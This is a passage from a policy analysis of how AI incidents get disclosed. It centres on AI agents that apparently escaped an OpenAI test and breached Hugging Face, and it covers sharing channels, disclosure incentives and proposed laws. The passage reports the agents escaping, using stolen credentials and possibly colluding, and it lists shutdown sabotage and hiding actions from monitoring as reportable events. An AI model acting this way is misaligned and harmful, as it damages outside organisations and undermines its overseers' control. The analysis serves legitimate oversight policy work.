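**Abuse contacts.** Internet registries publish a contact for complaints about each block of network addresses. Firm B could look up which cloud company owns the address behind the flood and send that company logs of the flood. The cloud company could slow or stop firm A's machine, or forward the complaint to A, without giving B its customer's name. Many model providers also take reports of misuse, but B would have to know which provider to contact. These contacts receive many complaints, some of them false, and nobody is obliged to answer quickly. Messages can also fail to reach the right people. OpenAI's July 17 inquiry may never have reached Hugging Face's investigators.

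Banks, hospitals, technology firms and others exchange warnings about attacks through membership organizations called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). These centres typically share technical clues, such as network addresses and server names, and can often leave out the name of the member that supplied them. A centre could have circulated the name of OpenAI's server once Hugging Face had found it, but that would have helped only if somebody at OpenAI had received the name and recognized it.

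**The Frontier Model Forum**, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members, then six large AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. The Forum is the most natural place for one developer to warn another that agents have escaped from a test. But Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21, so any earlier warning from OpenAI under the agreement had no visible effect. The agreement also gives victims outside the Forum no right to be told.

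**Government cyber agencies.** An agency such as CISA or the UK's National Cyber Security Centre can pass a warning between companies that don't know or trust each other. It may also be able to find the owner of an attacked system when the reporting company cannot. This could have helped Anthropic, which struggled to reach one of its victims.

An agency that received reports from both organizations could also match them, much as Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually did on their own. At present, the two reports would often go to different agencies. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion. A report from OpenAI under California's law would have gone to the state's emergency office. A small team that compared the reports sent to both agencies might do more for attribution than a shorter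 deadline for either report.

### What the recipients may pass on

Organizations are more willing to share sensitive information if they can control who sees it next. Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol for this, a set of markings maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Marking | Who may see the information | Example |
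|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it | A list of stolen passwords that still work |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | Log excerpts that include customers' data |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | A compromised account at a hosting company |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | The name of a server used in an attack |
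| CLEAR | Anyone | The dates of the incident and the kinds of systems affected |

One incident may need several markings. OpenAI could have sent Hugging Face the stolen credentials under RED, given a sector centre the server name under GREEN and announced the escape under CLEAR. Marking everything RED would be a mistake, because the recipient would need permission even to tell the colleagues who have to cancel the credentials.

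The markings are a convention and aren't legally binding on their own. A recipient that ignores them may lose the sender's trust, and perhaps its membership of a sharing group, but usually faces no other penalty unless a contract imposes one. The markings also don't override a court order or a duty to report to a regulator. A company that wants stronger protection needs a confidentiality agreement or a law that limits how others may use what it shares.

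In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some liability when they share technical details of cyber attacks, and exempts certain exchanges from competition law. But the Act expired on October 1, 2025, and according to JD Supra, Congress revived it that November only until January 30, 2026. A company deciding whether to share needs to know that the protection will still exist if someone sues later. It is also unclear whether a strange result from a model in a test would count as information about a cyber threat if no attack has happened yet.

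### Why a developer might stay silent

The most obvious reason not to disclose an incident is liability. From an honest account, the victim learns whom to sue and gets much of the evidence. The account may also show, as OpenAI's did, that staff saw warning signs and carried on. Customers and investors may also punish a company that admits to an incident but not competitors that disclose less.

Criminal law adds some risk. The main US computer crime law generally requires intentional or knowing access without permission, and a developer whose agent escaped by accident has a good argument that it did not intend such access. That argument is weaker if the developer knew about an earlier escape and ran the same test again. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would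 withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

Competition law is a weaker reason for silence. Developers are rivals, so regulators might suspect them of restricting competition if they agreed to delay their products after an incident. Sharing a stolen password or the name of a compromised server is very different from such an agreement. Lawyers may still prefer silence when the distinction isn't clear, especially if the discussion could turn to release plans.

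Some reasons for delaying notification are better than others. Disclosing details early can help attackers, but a company can say what happened without describing the methods. A provider also owes its customers confidentiality. However, if provider P finds that firm A's agent probably harmed firm B, it can warn B about the harm before deciding whether it may name A. Uncertainty about the match is rarely a good reason not to warn a company whose credentials may be in danger, since the provider can say the match is only probable.

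A developer also has reasons to disclose harm. It may lose less by reporting an incident itself than by waiting for someone else to reveal it, and a victim that hears early can limit the damage. OpenAI might have expected exposure, since Hugging Face had already called in law enforcement and held evidence containing the name of OpenAI's server. Anthropic's decision to disclose is harder to explain this way because its known victims hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic may have cared about its reputation for openness, or worried that an employee would leak the story. OpenAI's disclosure also made it easier for Anthropic to admit to a similar problem.

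### Penalties, safe harbours and investigators

A simple calculation shows how policy could change the decision. Suppose disclosure would cost a developer $20 million in claims and lost business. If it stays silent and someone finds out, it pays the same $20 million plus a penalty for hiding the incident. A developer that cared only about money would disclose if

cost of disclosure < chance of being found out × (cost if found out + penalty)

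With a penalty of $1 million, the developer would disclose only if it put its chance of being found out above 95% (20 ÷ 21). That is the maximum penalty for a first violation in all three states, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), although New York and Illinois allow $3 million for later ones. A pending bill published by the New York State Senate confirms that New York's penalties cover failures to report. New York's law originally set $10 million for a first violation, which would have lowered the threshold to 67%.

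If the chance of being found out were only 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $180 million to make disclosure worthwhile. Legislators would probably hesitate to set a penalty that large for a late report, and it might make companies afraid to investigate.

A safe harbour lowers the cost of disclosure. Suppose a developer that reported promptly would lose only $5 million, because regulators would not fine it and nobody could use the report itself as evidence against it. If the chance of being found out were 10%, the developer would still stay silent, because silence would cost an average of $2.1 million. If investigators raised the chance to 30%, silence would cost an average of $6.3 million, and the developer would disclose. Without the safe harbour, it would stay silent even then, because disclosure would cost $20 million.

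The figures are invented, but they suggest that legislators should combine the two measures. The safe harbour should also require the developer to notify the victim as well as the government, and should leave the victim free to sue using other evidence. Removing the victim's claim entirely would save the developer money at the victim's expense.

Outside investigators would have to choose which records to examine, because a developer that selects the period and the transcripts can leave out an unreported incident. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, but DLA Piper explains that the auditors check compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Incident reporting is in a different section. The frameworks must describe how a company identifies and responds to critical incidents, so an auditor may find problems there, but nothing clearly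 requires the auditor to search for unreported harms to outsiders.

Employees can also make discovery more likely. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report safety problems, according to DLA Piper, while New York's RAISE Act has no such provision. An employee who saw the same warning signs as OpenAI's responders could report them sooner than an annual audit would.

### The calls for fuller disclosure in July 2026

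The Record noted that OpenAI did not say in its first public account, on July 21, what data the agents had reached or how long they had had access. The two companies also described the break-in differently. Hugging Face wrote about a malicious dataset, and OpenAI about stolen credentials and an unknown flaw. These could have been parts of one attack, but readers couldn't yet tell how they were connected.

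Forlini (2026) collected the main demands three days later in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research center at Georgetown University, wanted more detail about the case and about how all AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, asked for a detailed transcript to learn whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its goals. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later became one of the independent reviewers at OpenAI, posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded.

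Michele Catasta, president of the AI coding company Replit, expected similar incidents to become much more common and wanted the industry to prepare. Disclosure would help because other developers could check their own tests for the same faults, as Anthropic did.

On July 24, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it. The August report answered many of the questions about what each model had done and which warnings staff had missed. The independent review answered some of Schulman's questions about the agents' reasoning. Toner's broader request remains largely unmet. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months, but those summaries are confidential.

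### Bills after the intrusions

The most direct response in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 and cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report certain events:

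- at least 10 deaths
- at least $100 million in damage
- sabotage of an instruction to shut down
- a model hiding its capabilities or actions from monitoring
- a loss-of-control scenario

These thresholds are much lower than California's $1 billion and 50 victims. But the bill requires reports only for events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped from a structured test. OpenAI could therefore argue that the bill would not require it to report the case the bill's sponsors cite. A regulator might answer that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of any test, but clearer wording would avoid the dispute. California's exception is narrower because it applies only to deception, and only if the test was designed to provoke it.

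The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the exception can't have been written with this case in mind. It could be fixed by requiring a report whenever a test affects a system whose owner did not agree to take part. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Other proposals focus on outside audits. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organizations that audit large developers. Virginia has passed a law, SB 384, that requires officials to study a similar system. Better audits might uncover more incidents, but someone would still have to notify the victims.

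A federal law could also replace the states' reporting rules in practice. California, New York and Illinois each allow officials to accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as their own, though the Illinois bill also requires that standard to include independent audits. Congress could set such a standard with a single national report, and have CISA or another agency pass the relevant part to the affected organization. The state laws already require a date, an explanation and a short description of the incident. The national form would need two more lines, one for the names of the affected organizations and one for whether the developer has told them.
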